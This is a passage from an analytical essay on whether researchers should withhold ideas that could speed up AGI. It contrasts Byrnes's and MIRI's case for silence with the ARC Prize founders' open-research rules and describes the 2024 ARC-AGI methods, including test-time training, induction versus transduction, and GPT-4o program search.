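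People are already trying to work out the cortex's algorithm, and Byrnes desperately hopes they "continue to fail", at least until somebody has a much better plan for making the result safe. He expects the change to be even more sudden "if word gets out about how this kind of AI works". A group that was far ahead and kept the algorithm secret could use its lead for careful testing, though he thinks this would realistically gain months, not years.

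Byrnes doesn't claim to have the missing ingredient that this argument would keep secret. He writes that nobody knows how the cortex works and that the dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another. He does hint at views of his own when he bases his estimate of the necessary hardware on "lots of opinions about exactly what computations the human brain is doing" and adds, "I won't defend that here". But he then refers readers to another of his essays on the subject, so the remark doesn't show that he is hiding something dangerous. In a talk for the *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he also said that he believed brain-like AI was very likely but "won't argue for" it there. He didn't need to, since his case for studying it relied only on the weaker claim that people should prepare for any plausible route to general AI.

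Most of what Byrnes publishes is about safety. A summary of the *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his revised series for non-experts, describes brain-like AI as a system with an explicit reward function, which determines what counts as success for the AI. He considers the design of that function critical to alignment. In the talk, he divided the brain into a "Learning Subsystem" and a "Steering Subsystem". So he tells the public roughly what kind of system he expects and which part most needs careful design, while hoping that the learning algorithm stays undiscovered. That seems a sensible limit on what to publish, although a developer who found him convincing would still learn which kind of AI to work on.

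He has not abandoned the premise about language models. The later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* still discussed brain-like AI as a "qualitatively different next-generation AI", even though it took place after a new version of the programming tool Claude Code had surprised the interviewer with its abilities.

### Objections and replies

Other people may find the idea anyway. Soares admitted that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely others were to make the same discovery and waste effort on it. If several people know the idea, any one of them can make it public. Supporters of silence reply that even a temporary delay is worth having.

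How long silence could delay progress depends on how soon others would find the same idea. Byrnes points out that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, can go unnoticed for a surprisingly long time. He concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare when people could make extreme profits from them. This considerably weakens the case for silence, since many well-funded people now want to improve AI. But some of the case remains, because money can't guarantee a discovery. A $1 million reward hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

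Another objection is that the idea is probably not worth stealing. AI researchers see more proposals than they could ever try, and they have trouble knowing which ones work. Most have a favourite approach already, and they tend to ignore proposals that lack strong results or a famous name. Bostrom's fission example suggests the reply that even if a hundred readers ignore an idea, the next one may be ready to use it. Even so, the objection seems right about most untested ideas. The case for withholding is much stronger once someone has a working result, because readers no longer have to guess which proposal to believe.

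Silence also deprives researchers of criticism. MIRI expected less useful feedback from outsiders, as well as more trouble recruiting staff and raising money. Newcomers would find a norm of silence especially hard, since they usually establish themselves by publishing. But Soares reported that researchers had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider, and that they could think more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats because they could decide later whether to share an idea.

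This account is believable, though it comes from people who had chosen the policy. It is stronger evidence that privacy helps people have ideas than that it helps them find out which ideas are wrong. Asking a few trusted colleagues for criticism would often be better than either full publication or complete silence. But the group might not include the one person who would have spotted a mistake, and each new member makes a leak more likely.

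Secrecy also produces claims that nobody can check. When someone says "I know what is missing, but it would be dangerous to tell you", readers can't tell whether the discovery is real or mistaken. Readers who take the hazard seriously may even feel they shouldn't ask for the reasoning. Even without any secrecy, *Foom & Doom 1* drew a complaint from a commenter that its controversial claims rested only on the writer's intuition.

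This problem has partial remedies. A trusted expert could examine the idea in confidence, or the researcher could deposit a sealed, dated description and open it years later. The researcher could also publicly predict which tasks language models will keep failing at. Only the confidential review might be of much use to someone who has to decide today how seriously to take the claim.

Announcing that you have a secret is also risky. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. A blanket rule like MIRI's partly avoids this problem because it covers dull results as well as important ones. An individual who fully accepted the argument for withholding would not mention having anything to withhold, so nobody can identify the people who followed it most faithfully or work out how often they were right.

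The most awkward objection to secrecy, for people who care about safety, is that other safety researchers need to know what is coming. Byrnes thinks they have to prepare for brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant, because there will be too little time afterwards. He acknowledges that if the people who understand it "stay mum", that "rules out public risk evaluations, widespread alignment research" and most of the ways society could use AI to protect itself. But he expects the transition to be too fast for any of this to help if they talk.

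He responds by studying brains now and working on features he expects the new systems to share. This can succeed if the danger comes from those broad features, such as a reward function or the ability to keep learning after training, but if it comes from details of the algorithm, researchers who don't know them may prepare for the wrong problem.

Safety work can be hazardous even if it doesn't make AI more capable. If a researcher publishes a method that solves half of the alignment problem, a company might mistake it for a complete solution and go ahead with a dangerous system. The researcher could clearly explain what the method doesn't solve, but the warning would do little good if the company didn't believe that the other half of the problem existed. However, a researcher who hides every partial solution has to find the complete one without much help. Few groups can do that, so publishing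 with a warning seems better for most.

### AlexNot, an ingredient offered to everyone

Nicky Case and Nora Danger tried to discover what deep learning lacks by seeing how far they could get without it, and they published what they found. Their *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) presents AlexNot, a program that attempts ARC puzzles without any neural network.

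AlexNot is another attempt at program synthesis. Like Ferré's solver, it looks for the rule that compresses the examples best. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the more promising candidates and varies them. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the same childhood notions that Chollet used, guide the search. The program outputs a range of possible answers, each with an estimated probability.

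AlexNot alone scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger put this on a par with the three best contest scores of 2025, but those came from the private set, so the comparison is rough. When they combined AlexNot with NVARC, the leading neural system of the previous year, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They don't want the field to give up neural networks, and they take this result as evidence that the two approaches work better together.

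The paper and the code are free for anyone to use for any purpose. The paper also sketches how to extend AlexNot to ARC-AGI-3, and how language models might convert themselves into hybrids that include this kind of symbolic reasoning. The abstract claims that the program benefits "AI security", because people can read every step of its reasoning, and helps with "fighting the concentration of power in AI", because it runs on ordinary hardware. Neither the abstract nor the table of contents mentions any danger in publishing.

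Case and Danger could accept most of the withholding argument. They think that deep learning is missing something, that the remedy is an idea that needs little computing power, and that they have part of it, and they plainly want other people to use it. They disagree with Byrnes about whether finding the missing ingredient sooner is worse. If it makes AI easier to understand, finding it early could be good for safety. That holds for AlexNot, because a person can inspect its programs. It is less clear for a hybrid, because its neural network would be as hard to read as before and the whole system might be considerably more capable.

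Case and Danger also disagree with Byrnes about the effects of cheap AI. They think running AI on cheap hardware would prevent a few companies from controlling it. Byrnes expects the low cost to put superintelligence within reach of tens of thousands of people and organisations, any one of which could make a fatal mistake.

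## June 2024: the ARC Prize and its founders' case for open research

Chollet and Knoop announced the ARC Prize on 11 June 2024. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both founders on his podcast that day, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024). Chollet told him that the goal was "to accelerate progress towards AGI", so people had to publish any real progress for others to build on.

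Knoop had heard about Chollet's 2019 paper during the pandemic, found it interesting and put it aside. In January 2022 he read a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to work through a problem step by step. The results surprised him so much that he gave up his executive job at Zapier to do AI research there. When he later looked up the scores on ARC, he expected them to be near the human level, as they were on most other tests, but they had barely improved. He spent a year asking people in AI about the test and found that very few had heard of it. Early in 2024 he flew out to see Chollet with some ideas for solving it, and he later put $1 million of his own money into the prize.

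Patel had a similar experience a few days before the launch. Over dinner he showed an ARC puzzle to some experienced machine-learning researchers, who didn't know the test and assumed a language model could solve it. They gave ChatGPT a screenshot, and it failed.

Chollet thought ARC was obscure because researchers flock to a test only after some group has made a first breakthrough on it, and ARC had been too hard for anyone to make one. He also said that the big laboratories had tried ARC, got bad results and published nothing. He didn't name the laboratories, so the claim is hard to check. If it is true, ARC was less neglected than the published record suggests.

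### What they thought had stalled

In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2024) argued that "AGI progress has stalled". It drew on Chollet's earlier distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one, and claimed that language models memorise patterns of reasoning and reuse them. The organisers argued that further progress would require new architectures or algorithms that let a system learn while it works on a problem. As evidence, they cited the slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 while models reached human level on one conventional test after another.

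The claim makes sense only on Chollet's definition of intelligence. OpenAI's better-known definition of AGI is a system that can do most of the economically useful work people do. Two weeks after the launch, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, Knoop said that existing kinds of model might be "within spitting distance" of that. Chollet told Patel that memory alone could automate almost any work that never changed, and that larger models would keep paying off commercially. So the founders were not predicting that language models would stop getting more useful. Hearing that AGI was stalled in Chollet's sense would do little to reassure someone worried about mass unemployment or criminal uses of AI.

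Patel put the opposing view to Chollet. Patel's friends who expected AGI within a couple of years agreed that scaling wasn't enough, and they wanted to add deliberate reasoning to a language model, perhaps by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of thought that ended in correct answers. They thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet replied that it was "the very hard and unobvious part" and that enlarging the memory was the easy part. Both sides roughly agreed on what language models lacked, but disagreed about how hard it would be to add.

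Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. But if one did, and its developers had not trained it on material meant to anticipate the test, he thought AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI.

### Five to ten years

On the podcast, Chollet said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years", and gave two reasons.

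Chollet said that four years earlier, researchers had published all the best results, and that OpenAI caused a "complete closing down" of that practice. ARC Prize's announcement dates the change to GPT-4, whose technical report gave no technical details, and adds that Google's report on its Gemini models did not explain how they handled very long inputs. Knoop thought this secrecy was especially short-sighted because language models came out of open research. Their basic design, the transformer, grew out of years of published work on machine translation, in which different teams built on one another's results.

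The other reason was that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Chollet thought they led away from AGI and were taking resources that could have gone to other ideas. According to the announcement, investors put more than $20 billion into AI companies that were not working on general AI in 2023, and Google DeepMind moved many of its researchers onto Gemini. Chollet recalled that in 2015 or 2016 perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked in AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

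He didn't explain how he got from these reasons to a figure of five to ten years. GPT-4 had come out only 15 months before the interview, so most of that delay would still have been ahead. The figure is best read as a guess about how long the field would keep pursuing the wrong approach.

The two reasons also conflict. If language models are an off-ramp, publishing the details of how OpenAI built GPT-4 might have drawn even more people away from better ideas. Chollet could answer that the laboratories also hid work that went beyond language models. He also expected a successful system to use deep learning, but in that case the money spent on language models was at least partly an investment in AGI, and the delay would be shorter.

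If a company did delay AGI by five to ten years, as Chollet alleged, that would be very good news for anyone who wants more time to make AI safe, whatever the company's motives.

### What the rules paid for

The grand prize was $500,000 for the first team to score 85% on the 100 private tasks. Nobody won it in the first three months, so in September ARC Prize (2024) raised it to $600,000, as Knoop had promised at the launch. The high threshold was meant to attract a breakthrough, since small improvements to existing programs were unlikely to lift the record from 34% to 85%. In an update the day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) called the exact figure "somewhat arbitrary" and said the organisers had considered thresholds as high as 95% to 100%. They also admitted that they had wrongly presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation tasks.

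The limit of 12 hours on one graphics processor allowed about seven minutes per puzzle. The organisers meant it to reward efficiency, because a program with unlimited computing power could try every possible rule, and people don't solve the puzzles that way. They also wanted to limit costs, since Kaggle had to run every entry. The limit was still twice that of the previous contest, because the record-holding program had used all the time it had.

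The ban on internet access was meant to prevent cheating and leaks, but it also meant that nobody could enter with GPT-4 or any other model that runs only on its maker's computers. This was the most common complaint on the first day. The organisers had already set up a second leaderboard, with no prize money, where people could use such models. For the main prize, contestants had to use models they could download and include in their entry, which suited the founders' hope that outsiders would be able to reproduce and extend the winning system.

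Contestants could collect prize money only if they put their code and methods in the public domain. Knoop explained that contestants usually hide their best ideas to protect their lead. He wanted an annual contest, with a few months between rounds for everyone to study the best entries, so that the whole field would start the next round from the same level. If somebody beat the test in private, the prize would stay open until somebody else did it in public.

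This rule had a weakness in the first year. Contestants made their last entries on 10 November and, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), then had until 24 November to publish. A team could therefore learn its score before deciding whether the prize was worth disclosing its solution. MindsAI, which had the highest score, kept its solution secret. The rules for *ARC Prize 2025* fixed this by requiring teams to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

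A separate award for papers began at $50,000 and rose to $75,000 in September. It was meant for new concepts that hadn't produced a high score. This suited a contest whose organisers believed the field lacked ideas, because a new idea often does worse at first than an old one that people have spent years tuning.

Another criticism was that $1 million is a tiny reward for an invention that could be worth far more. The organisers replied that the money was meant to attract attention, and the prize drew 675,000 views on social media and 700 entrants on Kaggle in a little over a day. But the criticism was partly right about the open-source rule. A few thousand dollars and some recognition could be an excellent reason for a student to publish, while a startup that thought it knew how to build AGI would be foolish to reveal its method for so little. In December, ARC Prize (2024) admitted that the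 incentive had not suited well-funded startups, several of which had begun working on the test.

### The October tour and the preferred remedy

By mid-September 921 teams had entered, but only 17 had scored above the 26% that anyone could get by running published code. The founders wanted more strong contestants, so they planned a university tour, which ARC Prize (2024) announced as a way of "enlisting top AI students and researchers". The talk's abstract, in ARC Prize's *2024 University Tour* (2024), claimed that the field was no closer to true general intelligence than in 2017. In October Knoop and Chollet visited 13 American universities and met more than 1,500 students and professors, according to ARC Prize (2024). They also spoke to 75 researchers and startup founders at the New York office of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

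Knoop and Chollet gave the talk online on 24 October and then published the notes as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024). Chollet divided thinking into two types. One is fast and approximate, like recognising a face, and neural networks are good at it. The other is slow and exact, like working out a sum, and for this he recommended a search over programs. A chess player uses both, picking two or three promising moves by intuition and calculating only those. Chollet wanted a neural network to guide program synthesis in the same way, by picking out the few programs worth testing.

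He then promised to tell his listeners exactly how to solve ARC and win the prize, and described two approaches. Both depend on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to things so that similar things get similar numbers.

- **A map of grids.** Find the input grid and the output grid on the map and draw a line between them. The grids along the line should roughly correspond to the steps of the solution. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to keep the largest shape and mirror it. With a good map, the line would pass near a grid that contains only the largest shape, not yet mirrored, and that would tell the search to look for two short programs instead of one long one.
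- **A map of programs.** Put the programs themselves on the map, so that the search can start in a promising region and ignore most of the others.

This is a fairly loose research proposal. Chollet didn't say what network to use, what to train it on or how to get the maps right, and he reported no results. One obvious problem with the first approach is that nothing guarantees that the points on a straight line between two grids are sensible grids, let alone useful steps. Chollet said that people had "only started scratching the surface" of these ideas. The general plan of guiding program synthesis with neural networks was also at least four years old by then. A good graduate student could have started a project after hearing the talk, but would still have had to invent most of the system.

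In June, Chollet told Patel that test-time training was what made Jack Cole's system at MindsAI work, and that without it the score would be 1% or 2%. MindsAI had already discussed the idea in public, but Chollet was telling a large audience how much the leading method depended on it. Anyone who could train a small language model could try it that week.

In the September update, the organisers also listed open problems and asked readers for suggestions. One problem was how to narrow the search to a handful of programs, as people do. Another was how a program could set intermediate goals on a puzzle it had never seen.

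In the October talk, Knoop also compared the leading entries with two closed systems: AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to prove mathematical theorems, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The companies had published little about how either worked. Knoop expected contestants to release several open re-implementations of such systems by the end of the year. The prize would then encourage new ideas and also pay people to rediscover methods the laboratories had kept private.

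### Safety and regulation

The launch interview with Patel lasted an hour and a half and did not cover the dangers of AGI, although the founders' stated aim was to speed up its arrival. Knoop discussed the dangers on Sequoia Capital's podcast, where he called the fear of a disaster after superintelligence a "mythical story" that people had reasoned their way into without empirical evidence. He thought regulators should see what systems can do before making decisions, because acting earlier risked cutting off very good futures. He also expected AGI to arrive through a series of small improvements, which would leave time to study each one.

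The founders' main complaint about regulation followed from their view of language models. In the launch announcement, they objected that a mistaken belief that AGI was imminent had led regulators to consider "roadblocks" to AI research. In a December post, ARC Prize made the same argument about SB 1047, a California bill prompted by the existential risks of AI. It described the bill as rooted in the belief that larger language models would become AGI, and agreed with Governor Gavin Newsom's veto.

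"The truth is no one knows how to build AGI" is a fair reason not to regulate as though somebody did, but the contest existed to change that. If it had succeeded, that reason would no longer have applied, and the answer would already have been in the public domain. Waiting to see what a system can do works well when a company can withdraw a dangerous product, but nobody can withdraw published code.

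Knoop could reply that a program that solves grid puzzles is harmless and would need much more development before it could do anything alarming. The organisers did expect a solution to resemble the discovery of the transformer, which other people then had to build on and scale up. That work might take long enough for regulators to act. It took several years for the transformer, but the companies that would do the scaling now have far more chips and money.

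In January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) said its purpose was to inspire progress by publicising basic human abilities that AI lacked, and that it was "not trying to measure AI risk". Such a test could still help people who worry about risk, because it gives them some warning when a limitation disappears, but the founders did not give that as a reason for running it.

### How people received it

Few people seem to have objected that the prize was dangerous. On the second day, the organisers answered the most common criticisms, which were about the computing limits, the size of the prize and whether solving the puzzles would matter in the real world.

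Some alignment researchers treated the prize as a challenge. Patel told his friends Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris about it before the launch, and they stayed up that night trying to get Anthropic's Claude Opus to solve the puzzles. They reported a score of about 25% on public tasks. Within a week Greenblatt had the much higher GPT-4o result that Shlegeris publicised, and published his method. Both men worked in AI safety, so their enthusiasm is some evidence that they didn't think solving ARC would bring a catastrophe noticeably closer.

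Other people concerned about AI risk mostly argued online about whether Chollet was right. Several liked the benchmark and objected only to his more sweeping claims about language models. Their reaction makes sense if, as many of them thought, language models were already on course for AGI. A $1 million prize for alternatives would then hardly matter beside the billions that companies were spending on language models, and ARC would be interesting mainly as a way to find out who was right. People who agreed with Chollet that language models lacked something essential had much more reason to be alarmed, but there were fewer of them in AI safety.

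The academic objections were about measurement. In *Arc Prize for AGI* (Park, 2024), a mailing-list discussion, John Sowa called the prize a "phony competition", arguing that nobody knows how to measure intelligence and that the contest could measure only skill at an artificial test. Melanie Mitchell was much friendlier in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. She welcomed the attention the prize would bring to abstraction and analogy, but disliked adding "AGI" to the name and warned about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. She suggested changing the hidden tasks continually. Her warning, if right, also bears on safety, because a contest that mostly produced tricks for grid puzzles would neither advance AGI much nor do much harm.

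### The same diagnosis, the opposite advice

Knoop and Chollet accept the first two premises of the withholding argument, that language models won't reach general intelligence and that they lack an idea more than they lack computing power. Chollet thinks he has part of that idea, and the contest was a bet that publishing ideas gets them into use sooner. In the October talk, Knoop guessed that a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card, and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could beat ARC. That would be the kind of breakthrough Steven Byrnes fears, one that needs little computing power.

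The founders reject the last premise, that sooner is worse. This is mostly because they hope AGI could do things like make discoveries alongside people, and because Knoop doubts that any evidence supports the disaster stories. In the material they published around the launch, neither founder tried to estimate the chance of a disaster and weigh it against the benefits. The two sides agree about so much else that ARC scores can't settle this disagreement. Each month the test stayed unsolved was a reason for the founders to increase the prize, but a believer in withholding would have seen the same result as a reason to say less.

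The founders' better argument was that open research would spread AGI more evenly. They wrote in the announcement that the leading laboratories "quietly believe new ideas are needed" and were betting on finding them in-house. If so, a lone researcher who keeps quiet won't stop the search, and may only ensure that a large company finds the answer first and keeps it secret.

It is less clear that publishing helps the small competitors most. A large laboratory can also read the public code, combine it with its own unpublished methods and run the result on far more chips, while the contestants get nothing in return. Even if publishing distributes AGI more fairly, Byrnes would still object that AGI would arrive earlier and more people would have it.

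## June to December 2024: the methods the open competition produced

The 2024 contest ended in November with the grand prize unclaimed. ARC Prize (2024) announced that 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries and that the best score on the private set had risen from 33% to 55.5%, almost 30 points below the grand prize threshold. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that researchers also submitted 47 papers.

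MindsAI scored 55.5% but kept its code private, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects. On the second leaderboard, which allowed commercial models, startup founder Jeremy Berman ranked first, a joint team from MIT and Cornell second, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research third.

| System | Main method | Hidden tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Test-time training | 55.5% (private) | – |
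| The ARChitects | Test-time training | 53.5% (private) | – |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | Test-time training of a very small model | 40% (private) | – |
| Jeremy Berman | Program search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% (semi-private) | 58.5% |
| MIT and Cornell | Test-time training plus program search | 47.5% (semi-private) | 62.8% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Program search with GPT-4o | 43% (semi-private) | 42% |

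With only 100 hidden tasks, a system that solves about half of such puzzles can easily gain or lose five points by luck, so the order of the top two teams means little. Nobody can say whether Berman's system was better than the ARChitects', because the two ran on different tasks. The public scores need even more caution. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* warned that many leading models had trained on material from GitHub, a code-sharing site that includes solutions to the public tasks.

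In December 2024, the organisers wrote that five months of effort without a grand prize winner was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". I think that was too strong. The contest could only find a solution that ran offline on modest hardware and whose owner was willing to give it away, and OpenAI announced o3 later that month.

ARC Prize also said that progress towards AGI was "no longer stalled" and gave the contest part of the credit for a change of mood in the field. It cited AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind published in July, and o1, which OpenAI released in September. The contest can hardly have influenced AlphaProof, which came out within seven weeks of the contest's launch.

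### Training on the puzzle in hand

Test-time training did best under the contest's rules. MindsAI had shown in 2023 that it worked on ARC, but the most careful public study of why it works came from MIT. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, started from Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, and first trained it on a large number of artificial puzzles in the style of ARC. Their program then did the following for each new puzzle:

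1. It hid one of the example outputs and treated it as the missing answer. A puzzle with three examples gives three practice puzzles of this kind, and the program knows the answer to each.
2. It made altered copies by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping the colours and changing the order of the examples. Three practice puzzles, in eight orientations and two orders, already give 48 copies before any change of colour. The team stopped at 250.
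3. It trained an adapter on these copies. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while its original weights stay as they were. Each puzzle got a fresh one.
4. It had the adapted model answer the real puzzle in several orientations, turned the answers back the right way round and held a vote. The three most common answers from each orientation went into a second round, and the two most common answers overall became the two permitted attempts.

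The cross-and-corner puzzle from the first section shows what the model can learn in training. If the program hides the output of Example 2, nothing in Example 1 suggests that 2s get 4s at their corners, so the model will probably get the practice puzzle wrong. Training then adjusts its weights towards the right answer, and the model can use what it learned about 2s on the real test grid.

The team measured what each part contributed by removing it and testing a small version of Llama on 80 of the public evaluation tasks. The model solved 5 tasks without test-time training and 29 with the full recipe. (The paper prints these as percentages, but its other figures fit only if they are counts.) The count of 29 fell by 16 without the rotations and other alterations, by 11 when the model trained on the example pairs one at a time without turning them into practice puzzles, and by 7 when all the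 puzzles shared one adapter.

So most of the benefit depended on knowing how to make good practice material. That takes some human knowledge of ARC, since somebody has to know that rotating a grid leaves the puzzle essentially the same.

A larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the model went from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation tasks. The team reached its better-known scores of 53.0% and 61.9% by adding another group's published models. (The team's results table and ARC Prize both give the higher score as 62.8%.) The researchers had chosen their training settings using 80 of the same 400 tasks, which they admitted might have introduced some bias.

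The idea behind test-time training is much older than the prize. Akyürek and colleagues trace it to 1992 work on "local learning", in which a system adjusts itself to the particular case it is given, and to a 2020 method for helping image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures. The founders had recommended a different approach in their October talk, guiding a search over programs. But test-time training does address Chollet's complaint that a language model stays the same when it is given something new, because it updates the model for each new task.

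The MIT team also tried the method outside ARC, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 kinds of difficult language problem. Given ten solved examples of each kind, the model averaged 50.5% without the extra training and 57.8% with it. Scores rose by at least two points on twelve kinds of problem and fell by at least two points on only two. The model gained most on closing nested brackets in the right order. Its accuracy at working out whether a logical expression was true fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

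The researchers suspect that the method helps more with structured patterns than with step-by-step calculation, but they leave the question open. The method's own developers ran this test, so it shows that the technique isn't limited to coloured grids but doesn't show that anyone else came to rely on it.

The ARChitects won the contest with the same general approach. They took an openly available model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on a single high-end graphics processor, a small amount of computing power by the standards of commercial AI. Barbadillo came second with a model one-sixteenth that size, according to Chollet and colleagues.

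The ARChitects' main refinement was their way of choosing between candidate answers, which gave their later paper, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), its title. Their program used the model to estimate how probable each candidate was in several altered versions of the puzzle, then multiplied the results. Suppose one answer gets 40% in each of three versions, while another gets 60%, 60% and 5%. The second has the higher average, but the first has the higher product, 6.4% to 1.8%. This suits ARC because an answer based on the correct rule should still look right after you rotate the grid, while one that depends on an accident of layout probably won't.

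*Product of Experts with LLMs* includes an impact statement that mentions "many potential societal consequences" and says none are worth highlighting. This is stock wording in machine-learning papers, so it is weak evidence of what the team believed. But it suggests that nobody required contestants to think about the withholding argument before publishing.

### Writing a program or drawing the answer

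The published models that MIT borrowed came from a Cornell-led group. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) won the contest's $50,000 first prize for papers. The group asked whether a learner should work out the rule and then apply it (induction) or go straight from the examples to the answer (transduction).

For induction, they trained a model to write Python programs. They ran each program on the puzzle's examples, discarded those that failed, and used one that passed on the test grid. For transduction, they trained a model to draw the test output cell by cell without stating a rule. The ARChitects' and MIT's own models also used transduction.

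To make the comparison fair, the researchers started both models from the same version of Llama and trained them on the same problems. They built these problems from 100 of the easy public tasks. For each task, they wrote a description in English, a program that solves it, and a program that generates suitable new input grids. A language model then combined the descriptions into ideas for new puzzles and wrote code for them. Scores kept improving with more machine-made puzzles after additional handwritten solutions had almost stopped helping.

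In one comparison, induction solved 18.8% of the public evaluation tasks and transduction 15.3%. A combined system that tried induction first, and transduction only if no program fitted the examples, solved 26.5%. Each model failed most of the tasks that the other solved. To test whether this was due to chance differences between neural networks, the team trained many more of each type from different random starting points. Models of the same type still solved roughly the same tasks.

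Counting and doing several exact operations in a row are easy in code. Deciding whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical is awkward to define in code but easy for a network that has seen many shapes. Programs can also be checked against the examples, although a program can pass the check and still be wrong. In the cross-and-corner puzzle, a program that puts 4s around only the first 2 it finds would pass both examples, because neither has more than one 2, but fail on the test grid, which has two 2s. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave wrong answers on the test.

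Li and colleagues found this split surprising because, in theory, both models should give the same answers with unlimited training data. The result holds for networks with limited training, and it might disappear with much larger ones.

They then scaled up to 400,000 practice puzzles. Induction reached 38%, with 20,000 candidate programs for each task. Transduction reached 43%, with test-time training and re-ranking of its answers. The two methods together scored 56.75%, close to the human average of 60.2% but far below the best person's 97.8%. The systems did better than people on the fifth of the puzzles that people found hardest, and worse on the fifth that people found easiest.

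This was the most direct test in 2024 of the founders' preferred remedy, since the inductive model is a neural network that picks out programs worth trying. To fit the contest's limits on hardware and time, the team cut the number of programs from 20,000 to a few hundred and dropped test-time training. Induction alone then scored only 4% on the private set, while transduction alone scored 18% and the combined system scored 19%.

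So the founders' rules worked against the remedy they believed in. The founders could fairly say that the limits worked as intended, because a network that needs 20,000 guesses is not yet choosing its programs well. Li and colleagues seem undecided about better search. They take the 4% as a sign that a smarter search would greatly improve results, but later write that a cleverer neural search is "unlikely to be fruitful" and that the field needs representations that blend code and neural networks more thoroughly.

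Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane won third prize for a paper that tried something closer to the "map of programs" Chollet described in October. Their model represents programs as points in a continuous space and searches that space for a point that fits the examples. Chollet and colleagues called this a novel form of adaptation that neither retrains the model nor searches through written code. It is probably the best example from 2024 of the work the paper award was meant to reward.

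Li and colleagues also ask whether training on 400,000 puzzles is cheating on a test of learning from a few examples. They answer that the real training data was their final set of 160 handwritten solutions, and that the rest was computation. That answer is reasonable but incomplete. By Chollet's definition, the handwritten solutions are still priors, as is the library of grid functions the researchers wrote, and the finished system doesn't get better at learning as it solves more puzzles.

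The basic ideas behind the work predate the prize. RobustFill had compared the two approaches in 2017 and found induction better, and one of the Cornell researchers had already trained models on machine-made variations of handwritten programs. Li and colleagues tested their method only on ARC and a similar set of puzzles. They suggested it might also suit tasks such as extracting data from web pages, where a short program can express the answer.

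Cornell's work had its clearest influence on other contestants. Akyürek and colleagues at MIT applied their version of test-time training to Cornell's transductive model and scored 53.0%, compared with 39.3% for Cornell's version of the training. Adding Cornell's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, above both the 47.1% MIT had reached alone and Cornell's 56.75%. Li and colleagues report that the ARChitects also benefited from Cornell's data.

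This is how the founders hoped open research would work, though it may not all have been due to publication. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) mentions that the MIT and Cornell teams had existing relationships, so they might have collaborated anyway.

### Greenblatt's 5,000 programs

Greenblatt asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a very large number of programs, without doing any training himself. His post gives few details of some steps, but Melanie Mitchell describes the method in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*.

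Greenblatt began with a prompt about 50 pages long. It showed each grid as an image and in several text formats, and included handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o had to reason about the rule, plan the code and then write it. Greenblatt repeated this about 5,000 times for each puzzle and selected the 12 most promising programs. He then showed GPT-4o where their output differed from the correct output and asked for corrections, which produced about 3,000 more programs. He chose the answer for the test grid by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

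Greenblatt reported a standard error of five points for his 51% score because his sample had only 100 tasks. ARC Prize later recorded 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set, where it says the method used 2,048 programs per task. These two scores are close, which is a good sign, whereas the joint MIT and Cornell system scored 15 points lower on hidden tasks than on public ones.

Mitchell thought the method violated the spirit of the test. She compared it to a chess computer, which searches huge numbers of positions, while a good human player understands the position and so needs to consider only a few. She would have been disappointed to see ARC solved mostly by search.

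That is a fair description of how people differ from this system, but it understates GPT-4o's contribution. The winner of the 2020 contest would have had to try about 407 million chains to cover every combination of just four of his operations. Python is a far larger language, so a few thousand guesses would be hopeless unless GPT-4o could already narrow down which programs were likely to work. The system was closer to Chollet's guided search than anything that had scored as well before.

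Language models were writing programs for ARC before the prize. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI, reviews several of these efforts, including one that had GPT-4 state a rule in words and then turn it into code. It solved 27.5% of a sample of 40 easy tasks. Greenblatt mainly added careful prompting, a round of corrections and far more attempts.

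Similar methods were in use outside ARC. Mitchell compares Greenblatt's method to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that looks for mathematical discoveries by having a language model write programs. ARC Prize noticed that o1's accuracy rose with extra computation, much as Greenblatt's did. These similarities don't show that anyone copied Greenblatt, and the companies had been working on their systems for some time.

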